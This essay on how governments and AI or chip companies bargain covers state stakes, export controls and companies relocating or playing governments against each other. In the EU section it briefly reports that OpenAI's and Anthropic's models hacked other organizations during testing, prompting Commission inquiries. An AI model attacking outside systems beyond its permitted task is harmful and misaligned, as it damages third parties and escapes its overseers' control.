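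This apparent contradiction reflects two government aims. The government wants to build up Huawei and other domestic chip makers, which need customers. It also wants Chinese models to compete with American ones, and developers need Nvidia chips for that. A developer can use the second aim to argue for exceptions to the first, and the approvals suggest that this sometimes works.

The Chinese government also limits AI experts' travel and companies' foreign deals. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that the authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, out of concern that they might reveal secrets or be detained by the US. In April 2026 the state planning agency blocked Meta's purchase of Manus, an AI company whose Chinese founders had moved it to Singapore. Norris would see these limits as a way to make up for poor supervision,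 since a government can keep researchers at home even when it can't follow their work.

In return, developers get a protected market. OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their models in China, and Chinese rules would make it hard to do so. Local governments subsidize computing for AI firms, and some have cut electricity bills for data centres that use domestic chips. State-owned banks, hospitals and city governments buy Chinese models. These benefits matter more to a developer that sells to Chinese institutions than to one that mainly wants foreign programmers to download its models.

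### DeepSeek and Zhipu

Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek in 2023 with money from his hedge fund, High-Flyer, which had bought about 10,000 advanced Nvidia chips before the United States restricted their sale. DeepSeek had no outside investors when it released its R1 model in January 2025. State funds had little to offer Liang, who had told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that his problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money.

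DeepSeek's success made it more important to the government and brought it closer to officials. On the day of R1's release, Liang attended a meeting with Premier Li Qiang, and in February he joined a small group of business leaders who met Xi. The Information reported that by March, some DeepSeek employees could not travel abroad freely and the company was holding their passports.

DeepSeek kept some freedom to choose its chips. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that the authorities had encouraged the company to train its next model on Huawei chips. DeepSeek tried, with Huawei engineers on site, but could not complete a successful training run. It went back to Nvidia chips for training and used Huawei's for running the model, which is easier. No one has reported any punishment. The company had made an effort, and officials presumably cared more about getting a good model than about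 training it on Chinese chips.

DeepSeek also publishes its model weights, which limits what anyone can take from it later, because foreigners who have downloaded a model can keep running it whatever the Chinese government decides. The government has so far tolerated these releases and benefits from them, since foreign companies now build on Chinese models, but it could still stop future ones.

Zhipu, which took state money early, is a useful comparison with DeepSeek. In January 2026 it released an image model that it had trained entirely on Huawei chips. This may be because state-funded companies follow chip guidance more closely than private ones, but Zhipu also had a strong commercial reason to make Huawei's chips work. A year earlier, the US government had put it on the Entity List, which restricts American exports to named companies, so it had a worse outside option than DeepSeek. The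 two companies' tasks also differed, since an image model is less demanding to train than a frontier language model.

DeepSeek was subject to content rules, chip guidance and limits on travel even though it had no state shareholders. The comparison doesn't show that state ownership made Zhipu more obedient.

### The American stake in Intel

In August 2025 the US government agreed to take about 10% of the chip maker Intel for $8.9 billion. Two weeks earlier, Trump had demanded that Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign because of Tan's past investments in Chinese companies. Trump's tone changed after Tan visited the White House. The government paid for the shares mostly with money it had already promised Intel as grants under the CHIPS Act of 2022 and a related defence programme.

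Intel gave up shares for money it should have received without them. In return, the government dropped profit-sharing and repayment conditions attached to earlier grants, and Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, kept his job. Intel was also struggling to find customers for its factories, and a government with $8.9 billion invested in the company has an interest in its survival.

The government accepted unusually little power as a shareholder. It took no board seat and agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters. It also received a warrant to buy another 5% of Intel cheaply, but only if Intel's stake in its contract chip-making business falls below 51%. The warrant lets the government steer Intel through a contract, because Intel can still sell the factories, but doing so would let the government buy cheap shares and dilute the other shareholders.

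The government paid $20.47 a share for its stake in Intel, and by the end of 2025 the price was above $35, a paper gain of more than $6 billion. Within a month of the government's deal, Nvidia announced a $5 billion investment in Intel. This made people suspicious because Nvidia needed export licences from the same administration, but its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the administration had played no part. Outsiders can't easily check that, and other companies will face the same suspicion when they do business with a company the government partly owns.

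The stake in Intel also became a precedent. *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (Stan, 2026) reports that Trump had taken a stake in IBM too by June 2026.

### A share of Nvidia's sales

The US government claimed a share of Nvidia's revenue rather than ownership. In April 2025 it required a licence to sell the H20 chip to China, which amounted to a ban. It relented in the summer, and in August Trump announced that Nvidia and its competitor AMD would pay the government 15% of their revenue from certain chip sales to China in return for licences.

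The arrangement had legal problems because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the Export Control Reform Act forbids charging fees for licence applications. Later that month, Nvidia told investors that the government had not published any regulation to put the 15% into effect.

Chinese guidance made the question less urgent. Nvidia sold only about $50 million of H20 chips in the quarter that ended in October 2025, so the government's share would have been at most $7.5 million. In December Trump said Nvidia could sell the better H200 to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25%. The next month the administration imposed a 25% tariff on such chips as they entered the United States on their way to foreign buyers. It taxed the import instead of the export to avoid the constitutional problem. But in February 2026 Nvidia reported that it had still earned nothing from H200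 sales to China.

A revenue share takes a larger percentage of a company's margin than of its revenue. If Nvidia keeps 60 cents of each dollar after paying to make the chip, a 25% share of revenue takes about 42% of that margin. A company would accept this only if it could otherwise sell nothing.

More seriously, a share of the revenue gives the regulator a conflict of interest. Export controls are supposed to depend on whether a sale endangers national security, but the government earns more when it approves more sales. It would collect $2.5 billion on $10 billion of chips. Officials may still refuse dangerous sales, but other governments will find it harder to believe that the controls are only about security, and Washington needs those governments to enforce similar controls.

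### OpenAI's offer

OpenAI's proposal to give the US government a 5% stake at no charge became public on 2 July 2026. *OpenAI in talks to give Trump administration a 5% stake* (2026), a CNN report published by Egypt Independent, values the stake at $42.6 billion, based on the company's March valuation of $852 billion. Sam Altman wanted the other leading American developers to contribute 5% too, and all the shares to go into a fund like the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests the state's oil money and pays residents a yearly dividend.

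The timing may help explain the offer, which became public six days after OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and two days after the government lifted its controls on Anthropic's models. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI may hand Trump a 5% stake* (2026), a Reuters report, suggests the stake could help OpenAI improve its relations with the administration before its planned stock market listing.

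The idea of a government stake in OpenAI is older than the dispute over GPT-5.6. OpenAI had published a proposal for a "public wealth fund" in April, and The Next Web's *OpenAI has reportedly offered Washington a 5% stake worth $42.6bn* (2026) says that the talks had lasted more than a year. Hale's *'It would make 'em rich'* (2026) reports that Trump was also exploring stakes in AI companies in June, as a way to make Americans rich. The government's new willingness to block models may have made the offer more attractive to OpenAI without causing it.

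MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Sam Altman Floats Plan to Give US Govt 5% OpenAI Stake* reports that Senator Bernie Sanders wanted the public to own 50% of companies such as OpenAI, and that Altman discussed his own plan, a 5% government stake in OpenAI, with Sanders, Trump, Lutnick and Bessent. OpenAI's shareholders would roughly break even if giving up 5% lowered the chance of losing half the company by about ten percentage points. That is a large reduction to expect, since a later Congress could keep the 5% and still take the larger stake.

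The public's gain would be modest at first. The $42.6 billion in OpenAI shares works out to about $125 for each of about 340 million Americans. Paying out around 5% of that value a year, as the Alaska fund can, would give each person about $6 a year.

By early December, neither OpenAI nor the government had announced an agreement or a refusal. The Financial Times described the talks as early and said that a deal might need an act of Congress. PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026) reports that a source told Reuters the White House and Anthropic had not discussed a stake. The proposal may have become less urgent after the September accord gave both sides much of what they wanted without any transfer of shares.

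### What a stake changes

The case for a stake is that it aligns interests, because the government gains when the company does well. A 5% stake would add surprisingly little to the interest the government already has. Let *t* be the tax rate on profits and *e* the government's share of the equity. If the company eventually pays out all its profit, the government receives:

*t* + *e*(1 − *t*)

At the federal corporate tax rate of 21%, a 5% stake raises the government's share of profits from 21% to just under 25%. The stake matters more while a company such as OpenAI makes losses and pays little tax, because its shares have a market value long before it makes a profit.

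A stake could also protect the company from threats. In the earlier example, a penalty that would cost the company 30 and the government 10 let the government gain 10 in the bargaining. If the government owns part of the company, it also owns part of what it threatens to destroy. The threat then moves this much from the other shareholders to the government:

(1 − *s* − *e*)*p* − *sk*

where *s* is the company's share of the surplus, *p* is the penalty's cost to the company and *k* its direct cost to the government. With an equal split:

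| Government's stake | What the threat gains the government |
| --- | --- |
| None | 10 |
| 5% | 8.5 |
| 10% | 7 |
| One third | 0 |

A 5% stake gives a company a little protection, and only if the officials threatening it care about the stake's value. Hegseth's threats against Anthropic in February 2026 were about who controls military AI. It is hard to believe he would have softened them to protect a fund that pays citizens a few dollars a year, though a finance minister might have.

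The stake could also weaken regulation. If a safety rule reduced OpenAI's value by 10%, the public fund would lose about $4.3 billion at the March valuation, and opponents of the rule would certainly cite that loss. Alaskans have defended their dividend so fiercely that politicians find it hard to cut. An AI dividend might create a similar group of voters who want the companies to grow. That may be why the idea appeals to the industry, and it is a good reason for people who worry about AI safety to be wary of it.

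If the government owned 5% of OpenAI and none of Anthropic, it would gain 5 cents for every dollar of value that a contract moved from Anthropic to OpenAI. Altman's plan for every leading developer to contribute the same share mostly removes this problem, but the government would still be biased against companies outside the fund. For example, if a small developer's cheap model reduced everyone else's profits, the government would have a financial reason to support licensing rules that the developer couldn't afford to meet.

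### Does ownership predict control?

If ownership were a good guide to control, governments would have most influence over the companies in which they hold the largest stakes. The cases here don't follow that pattern:

| Company | Government's holding | Formal rights | What officials have done |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Intel | About 10% | No board seat | Demanded the chief executive's resignation before owning any shares |
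| Anthropic | None | None | Used export controls to restrict two models |
| ByteDance | 1% of a subsidiary | One board seat | Guided chip purchases and regulated content |
| Zhipu | Minority stakes through city-backed investors | Votes as a shareholder | Regulated content |
| DeepSeek | None when it released R1 | None | Regulated content, guided chip purchases and limited travel |

In both countries, legal and administrative power predicts better than ownership whether a government can stop a company from doing something. The American cases also suggest that influence often comes before ownership. Trump's pressure on Tan led to the Intel stake, and the licence requirement led to the claim on Nvidia's revenue. A researcher who found that governments have more influence over companies they partly own would need to check whether the influence or the stake came first.

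The size of an equity stake is a poor measure of the power it gives. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation owns only about a quarter of OpenAI's commercial company but controls it through the right to appoint its directors. The foundation's equity and share rights were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights*. A public fund with a 5% stake and no right to appoint directors would not have comparable power.

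A single share can give a government more control if it carries veto rights. When Japan's Nippon Steel bought US Steel in June 2025, the US government received a "golden share" that pays no dividend but lets the president veto some plant closures and a move of the headquarters. That September, US Steel reversed its plan to stop processing steel at a mill in Illinois after Lutnick objected. Chinese special management shares work in a similar way, but they deal with content rather than jobs.

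The United States and China differ most in what a company can do to resist the government. Anthropic could fight the Pentagon in court and stay in business. A Chinese founder who fought the internet regulator would risk the company's registration and perhaps his own freedom, and could not expect a court to rule against the party. In the bargaining formula, the penalty *p* is larger and less predictable in China. Pearson and colleagues are therefore right that party-state capitalism involves more than greater state ownership.

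The difference is smaller when a government wants a company to build something. The Chinese authorities could not make DeepSeek train a good model on Huawei chips, and the US government could not make customers want to use Intel's factories. Chinese officials can more easily demand that a company try, but they still depend on engineers who know more than they do.

Ownership may help a government steer a company in this way if it lets the government choose the managers. The public investors in Vale together had enough votes to have influence, but replacing the chief executive still took about two years of pressure. No government has comparable voting power in a leading American developer.

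A government may get a stake more quickly by lending to a company in trouble. In March 2009 the Obama administration made the chief executive of General Motors step down as a condition of further aid, when the Treasury was still only a lender. The Treasury took about 61% of the company that July. A frontier AI developer that had promised to buy more computing than it could pay for might be in a similar position, and the government could ask for much more than 5%.

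## Playing several governments against each other

A company that dislikes its home government's demands can look for a better offer abroad. In spring 2026, while the Pentagon was trying to push Anthropic out of defence work, British officials were drawing up proposals to bring more of the company to London. Such an offer can help a company even if it never accepts, because the offer improves its outside option when bargaining with its home government.

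### What the strategy requires

The strategy requires at least two governments that want what the company has, an asset that can move between them, and a home state that allows the move. The UAE, for example, badly wanted OpenAI's data centre, but OpenAI could not use its offer until the US government agreed to let the chips go there.

A company can play governments against each other in three ways. It can invite them to bid for an investment it has not yet made, withhold a product from a government whose rules it dislikes, or move its headquarters to another country. Inviting bids is the safest, because the company has to build somewhere. Withholding a product means losing sales, and moving may provoke the government it is leaving.

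Suppose a data centre would earn its owner 50 in country A and 40 in country B, before any subsidy. A's government would pay up to 20 to get it, and B's up to 25. B can make its site worth at most 65, so A wins by paying slightly more than 15. Without B, A would have paid nothing. The winning subsidy is about:

(profit in B + B's highest bid) − profit in A

B's bid is therefore worth 15 to the company even though the company builds in A. If B was never a serious option, A has wasted its money, but A usually can't tell because only the company knows what it would earn in each place. In 2017 Amazon collected 238 bids from North American cities and regions for a second headquarters. It then chose New York and the Washington area, where it already had good reasons to be, and dropped New York after local opposition.

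Governments can protect themselves by agreeing to limit their bids. The EU's state aid rules do this for its members, but no comparable agreement binds Britain, the Gulf states and the United States when they compete for data centres.

### Bremmer's technopolar world

The political scientist Ian Bremmer has made the boldest case that technology companies can act independently of states. In *Big Tech's big challenge to the global order*, Bremmer (2021) called the emerging order "technopolar" because the largest technology companies had become geopolitical actors themselves. A state makes the law on its territory, but a company chooses the algorithms that run its platform and decides who may use it. According to GZERO Media's *The next great game*, Bremmer asked sceptics whether the American president or Meta's chief executive would do more to influence the 2022 midterm elections, and he thought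 the answer wasn't obvious.

Bremmer divided the companies, and the people who run them, into three types. By 2025 he had changed his mind about how they were doing, as he explained in an article for GZERO Media:

| Type | What Bremmer expected in 2021 | His view in 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Globalists | They would seek customers and influence everywhere | Apple and Tesla were suffering as open markets closed |
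| National champions | They would align with one government's goals | Microsoft and Palantir were thriving on close ties to Washington |
| Techno-utopians | They expected technology to make governments less important | Elon Musk, Peter Thiel and Marc Andreessen had turned to the state |

Only the globalists would normally play governments against each other, so the revision removes much of the support for the strategy. Bremmer still thinks the companies are powerful, but he now sees much of their power as tied to that of the American state.

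Starlink, the satellite service run by Musk's company SpaceX, provides the best evidence for the original claim. Ukraine's army relied on Starlink after the Russian invasion of 2022 and had no comparable supplier. Musk refused a request to extend coverage to Crimea for an attack on Russian ships. But in 2023 the Pentagon signed a contract for Starlink services in Ukraine, which gave the US government more say over them.

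Frontier AI developers are less independent than Bremmer's argument implies. People stay on a social network because their friends are there, but they can switch language models fairly easily. Developers also need chips and electricity, and governments can withhold both. Bremmer's types are also hard to apply because they describe whole companies, and one company can fit more than one type. Within a few months, Anthropic supplied the American military, refused the military's terms and expanded in London.

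### Where cloud companies build

If the American and Chinese governments decided where their cloud companies put data centres, the companies could not offer sites to the best bidder. Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins (2025) tested this in *Weaponised interdependence in a bipolar world* by counting the "availability zones" of three American companies (Amazon, Microsoft and Google) and three Chinese ones (Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent) as of October 2023. Each zone is roughly one to three large data centres. Of the 526 zones, 316 were in 37 countries and territories outside the United States and mainland China. The American companies owned 219 of these and the Chinese companies 97.

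The study compared three explanations for where cloud companies build data centres. Companies may follow trade, the two great powers may push their own networks into other countries, or those countries may choose the network that suits their security. The second and third explanations both predict that American allies will host American clouds, but they differ on countries that have had military disputes with one of the powers. That power might push its data centres into such a country to gain influence, while the country's own government would want to keep them out.

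The results favoured trade and the host countries' own choices. For a country that is average in other respects, the coefficients imply that American companies would own:

- 83% of the zones if the country had been in a military dispute with China since 1990
- 69% if it had been in a dispute with neither power
- 49% if it had been in a dispute with the United States

Countries that imported relatively more from the United States also hosted more American cloud zones. Taiwan imports much more from China than from the United States but hosted only American clouds, which illustrates the security effect.

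The evidence is fairly limited. It covers 37 places at one date, and none of the individual effects remains statistically significant when each country has its own baseline in the model. Companies may also avoid countries that could quarrel with the companies' home government, which would produce the same pattern even if the host governments made no choice. The distribution of zones is also changing quickly. Malaysia and Thailand had only Chinese zones in 2023, but Amazon opened its own in Malaysia in 2024 and in Thailand in 2025.

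Still, the study makes it unlikely that Washington and Beijing simply directed where their companies built. The companies therefore have some freedom to hold auctions, but host countries can also choose between suppliers. The finding may not extend to AI data centres, because the study counted zones rather than AI chips, and Washington controls AI chip exports much more tightly than exports of ordinary servers.

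### Britain's bid for Anthropic

British officials hoped to benefit from Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon. City AM's *UK eyes London expansion for Anthropic after US defence clash* describes proposals ranging from a larger London office to a dual share listing in Britain and the United States. One person familiar with the plans called the dual listing "the dream". Officials intended to present the proposals when Dario Amodei visited in late May. London's mayor, Sadiq Khan, had already written to him recommending the city.

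On 16 April, Anthropic, which had just over 200 staff in London, announced a new office there with room for 800. In *Anthropic expands in London as it looks beyond Pentagon dispute* (Shehadi, 2026), Rowan Wilkinson of the think tank Chatham House suggests that the company's dispute with the Pentagon may have sped up the expansion, and that the company may have been sending Washington a signal. But she also points to Britain's lower corporation tax and supply of AI talent, and thinks the expansion could well have happened within a few years anyway.

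The timing supports her caution. Anthropic made the announcement more than a month before officials planned to present their offer, and an office of that size usually takes months to arrange. OpenAI, which had no such dispute with the Pentagon, took a London office for 544 people in the same week, according to RTÉ's *OpenAI to open first permanent London office in 2027*. It had paused its British data centre a week earlier. Access to researchers and customers in London is a better explanation for both decisions than the Pentagon dispute.

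There is also no public sign that Britain's interest got Anthropic better terms from the US government. The Commerce Department's June ban on foreign users showed that a London office changes little. British staff there could not have used Anthropic's two best models even if the company had kept them running for Americans.

Opening a foreign office is also a weak bargaining threat because it moves so little of the company. Anthropic can employ 800 people in London while its headquarters and most of its computing stay under American law.

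### Staying out of Europe

Companies began threatening to leave the EU before it had finished writing the AI Act. In May 2023 Sam Altman said OpenAI might stop operating there if it could not comply, then said within days that it had no plans to leave. Meta went further in 2024 and withheld an image-processing Llama model from the EU, blaming unpredictable regulation. Its chatbot reached the EU in March 2025, about a year and a half after its American launch.

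A delay may be a bargaining tactic, or the company may need time to comply. It looks more like a tactic if the company names the rule it wants changed and launches once it gets the change. Meta launched its chatbot without a new law, so it had either solved its legal problems or decided it had more to lose by staying out of the market.

Leaving a market makes financial sense only if complying with its rules costs more than the market is worth. A small country with an expensive rule might lose a product, but the EU is too large for most developers to give up. A company may still stay out of the EU if it fears that other governments will copy the rule, because giving in would then cost much more than complying in Europe alone.

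The Commission's position strengthened on 2 August 2026, when it gained the power to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual sales. For a company that makes a fifth of its sales in the EU, the maximum fine would equal 15% of a year's European sales, so leaving would cost much more than paying it. The Commission can also restrict a model's access to the market. A company that threatens to withdraw its model is therefore threatening something the Commission could order itself, although European customers would suffer either way.

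OpenAI and Anthropic may be the first companies to face these powers, because their models hacked other organizations over the summer. In October the Commission asked both developers for details, including whether the attacks had affected anyone based in the EU. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal investigations could open that month or slip to January (cited in Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission said it was still assessing the companies' replies.

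The Commission may struggle to make a case, because the Act exempts research and both incidents happened during testing. Lawyers cited in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) dispute that the law applies to the incidents. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If the lawyers are right, the companies have a better defence than leaving Europe. There is no public sign that either has threatened to leave.

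Smaller companies might find it easier to relocate. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran, 2026) cites a 2022 survey in which 16% of AI start-ups were considering giving up AI development or moving it out of the EU. That figure combines two different responses, and many companies consider moving without doing it. The survey was also conducted before the EU's AI Act was final.

Lobbying (voice, in Hirschman's terms) seems to have worked better for the companies than leaving (exit). In July 2026 the EU postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems, after complaints from European companies as well as American ones. The American companies also had their home government's support, since the US had threatened tariffs against countries whose digital rules hurt them.

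### Manus and the move to Singapore

Moving the company itself should offer the most freedom, since it could put the company beyond its home government's reach. The clearest test so far is Manus, a start-up with Chinese founders. Manus is not a frontier AI developer, because its agent for tasks such as coding and market research runs on Western companies' models, but the Chinese government treated it as an important national asset.

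Manus closed its Chinese offices in July 2025 and re-incorporated its parent company in Singapore. *China blocks Meta's $2B acquisition of AI startup Manus* (Crellin, 2026) explains that the move got around US restrictions on investment in Chinese AI companies and Chinese limits on how far start-ups could transfer capital and intellectual property abroad. In December, Meta announced that it would buy Manus for more than $2 billion and said no Chinese ownership would remain.

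China's commerce ministry announced an assessment of the deal on 8 January 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *Office of the Foreign Investment Security Review Mechanism issued prohibition decision*). During the review, the authorities reportedly stopped Manus executives from leaving China (The Online Citizen, *China blocks Meta’s US$2B Manus acquisition amid intensifying AI rivalry*, 2026). On 27 April the state planning agency prohibited the purchase in a one-line statement and told the companies to undo it.

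Meta said the deal complied fully with the law, but it began to separate the two businesses. From the start of June, Meta kept Manus staff out of its internal data systems, according to The Business Times' *Meta starts unwinding Singapore-based Manus deal by splitting operations, data* (2026). In August, Manus said it would become independent again, an outcome that China Daily's *Manus to continue independent operation after acquisition falls through* (2026) calls rare for this kind of technology deal.

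*The Meta-Manus deal* (Zhou, 2026) explains how Beijing could claim authority over a company in Singapore. Chinese investment law covers indirect foreign investments, and regulators look at the substance of a business more than its registered address. They consider where engineers developed the technology, where the data came from and how closely key people remain tied to China. Zhou, a lawyer in Beijing, infers the reasons for this decision because the agency gave none.

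Beijing also had practical leverage. Some of the executives were within its reach, and advertisers in China provided about $18 billion, or 11%, of Meta's revenue in 2024. No one has reported that officials threatened this business, but Meta's managers would have known how much the company could lose.

Moving to Singapore let Manus sell to foreign customers and attract an American buyer for the company. But the move was not enough when the founders tried to sell the company to a competitor of China's own AI industry.

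The attempt may also have reduced other companies' options. Quartz (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that, in the weeks around the decision, Chinese agencies told Moonshot and StepFun not to accept American investment without clearance, and that ByteDance faced similar limits. A founder who wants to leave China now has a reason to do so before building anything valuable there.

### Renting chips in a third country

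A Chinese developer can train its models abroad without relocating. For years, American export controls mostly applied to the physical chips, so a Malaysian company could lawfully buy Nvidia chips and rent them to a Chinese customer. In 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives, trained a model on rented servers there, and taken the results home.

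This escape route meets the strategy's conditions better than the Manus case did. Data and model weights are easy to move, and the host country wants the rent. Beijing has reason to allow it because it lets Chinese models improve while their developers remain under Chinese control. But the United States, which is neither the developer's home state nor its host, still has influence over the chips.

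A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to close the route. It requires licences for advanced AI chips used in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*.

The rule works through the data centre's owner. Suppose the owner earns 30 a year from Chinese customers and could earn 20 by renting the same machines to others. It will replace the Chinese customers if serving them would cost it more than 10 a year in lost access to new chips, so Washington doesn't need to threaten a loss of the full 30. The threat is weaker where other customers are scarce.

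Chinese developers could lose a great deal. Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The estimate is plausible, but Moonshot would benefit if Chinese officials believed it, because they might then let the company buy more Nvidia chips in China.

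The rule is only a few weeks old, so evidence of its effects will take time to appear. Chinese companies might rent through subsidiaries or resellers, and a data-centre owner may not look hard into who is behind an order. A host government that resents the rule could turn to Huawei, but Huawei makes too few chips to replace Nvidia soon. Lehdonvirta and colleagues found that countries could choose between American and Chinese clouds; they have much less choice when buying the most advanced chips.

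### Using a foreign rival to get lighter rules at home

A company can also benefit from a foreign government without dealing with it, by telling its own government that strict rules will let the other country win. In the bargaining formula, the company is trying to convince officials that their outside option is worse than they thought. The tactic is easy to use because the company doesn't have to be able to leave.

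Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, calls the resulting policy the "Regulation Sacrifice", in which governments give up safety rules because they believe speed will make them more secure. In March 2025, when the Trump administration asked for advice on its AI plan, OpenAI warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030", and Google wrote that policy decisions would settle a global competition. In May the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which supporters said was necessary to beat China. Despite this argument, the Senate removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1.

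Abiri identifies three assumptions behind the argument: that a technological lead lasts, that rules slow companies down a lot, and that moving faster makes a country safer overall. He challenges the first by noting that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. This objection is weaker than it seems, because someone who fears China could reply that a narrow lead makes every month more valuable.

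His argument is more convincing when it considers how the rival will react. Suppose that dropping a rule gains a country *d* months and that each month of lead is worth *w*. Let *q* be the chance that the rival cancels the gain by dropping a similar rule, and *h* the extra harm the country should expect without its own rule. Dropping the rule is worthwhile only if:

*dw*(1 − *q*) > *h*

If the rival is certain to follow, both countries accept more danger and neither gains ground. But *q* may be well below 1 between the United States and China. China's rules on what models may write protect the Communist Party's control, and Beijing is unlikely to relax them just because California relaxes a safety law. The companies' argument is therefore stronger than Abiri allows, though it still depends on *h* being small, which the companies have an obvious interest in claiming.

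The tactic can also backfire. If AI will decide a contest with China, officials have a strong reason to control who may use it. The administration that opposed strict regulation for fear of losing the race also kept foreigners from using Anthropic's models on national security grounds. When Nvidia argued that export bans would help Huawei, the US government responded by asking for a share of Nvidia's revenue from China.

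### How governments play suppliers against each other

Governments can use the same methods on companies. In January 2021, Google threatened to withdraw its search engine from Australia over a law that would make it pay news publishers. Prime Minister Scott Morrison spoke to Microsoft, which offered to expand its search engine, Bing. Google stayed and signed deals with publishers. Bing had less than 5% of the Australian market, so a government's alternative can be worse than the product it would replace, as long as it is good enough to make leaving risky for the company.

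The Pentagon had an alternative supplier ready in its dispute with Anthropic. Within hours of Trump's order to stop using Claude, OpenAI announced an agreement to provide models for classified military systems. Anthropic could still refuse the Pentagon's terms, but it could no longer expect a refusal to leave the Pentagon without a leading model for long.

Smaller countries can try to keep both American and Chinese suppliers interested. Tran calls South Korea, Singapore and India "technological swing states", middle powers with technical ability and room to manoeuvre between Washington and Beijing. They can delay commitments, side with one power only on particular issues, or help write standards and certification schemes that both can accept. But if a country delays choosing a supplier, its hospitals and factories get the technology later.

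Washington can limit this by demanding exclusivity, as it did when the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China in return for chips. A downloaded Chinese model can still give a country an alternative when it negotiates the price of American services.

The EU can benefit from rivalry among the American companies. Meta refused to sign the EU's 2025 voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to, which made it harder for Meta to argue that no serious developer could accept the terms. If one developer leaves Europe, its competitors can take its customers, so each has a reason to stay. The Commission would have much more to fear if they all threatened to leave together, but European competition law forbids rivals to organize such a boycott.
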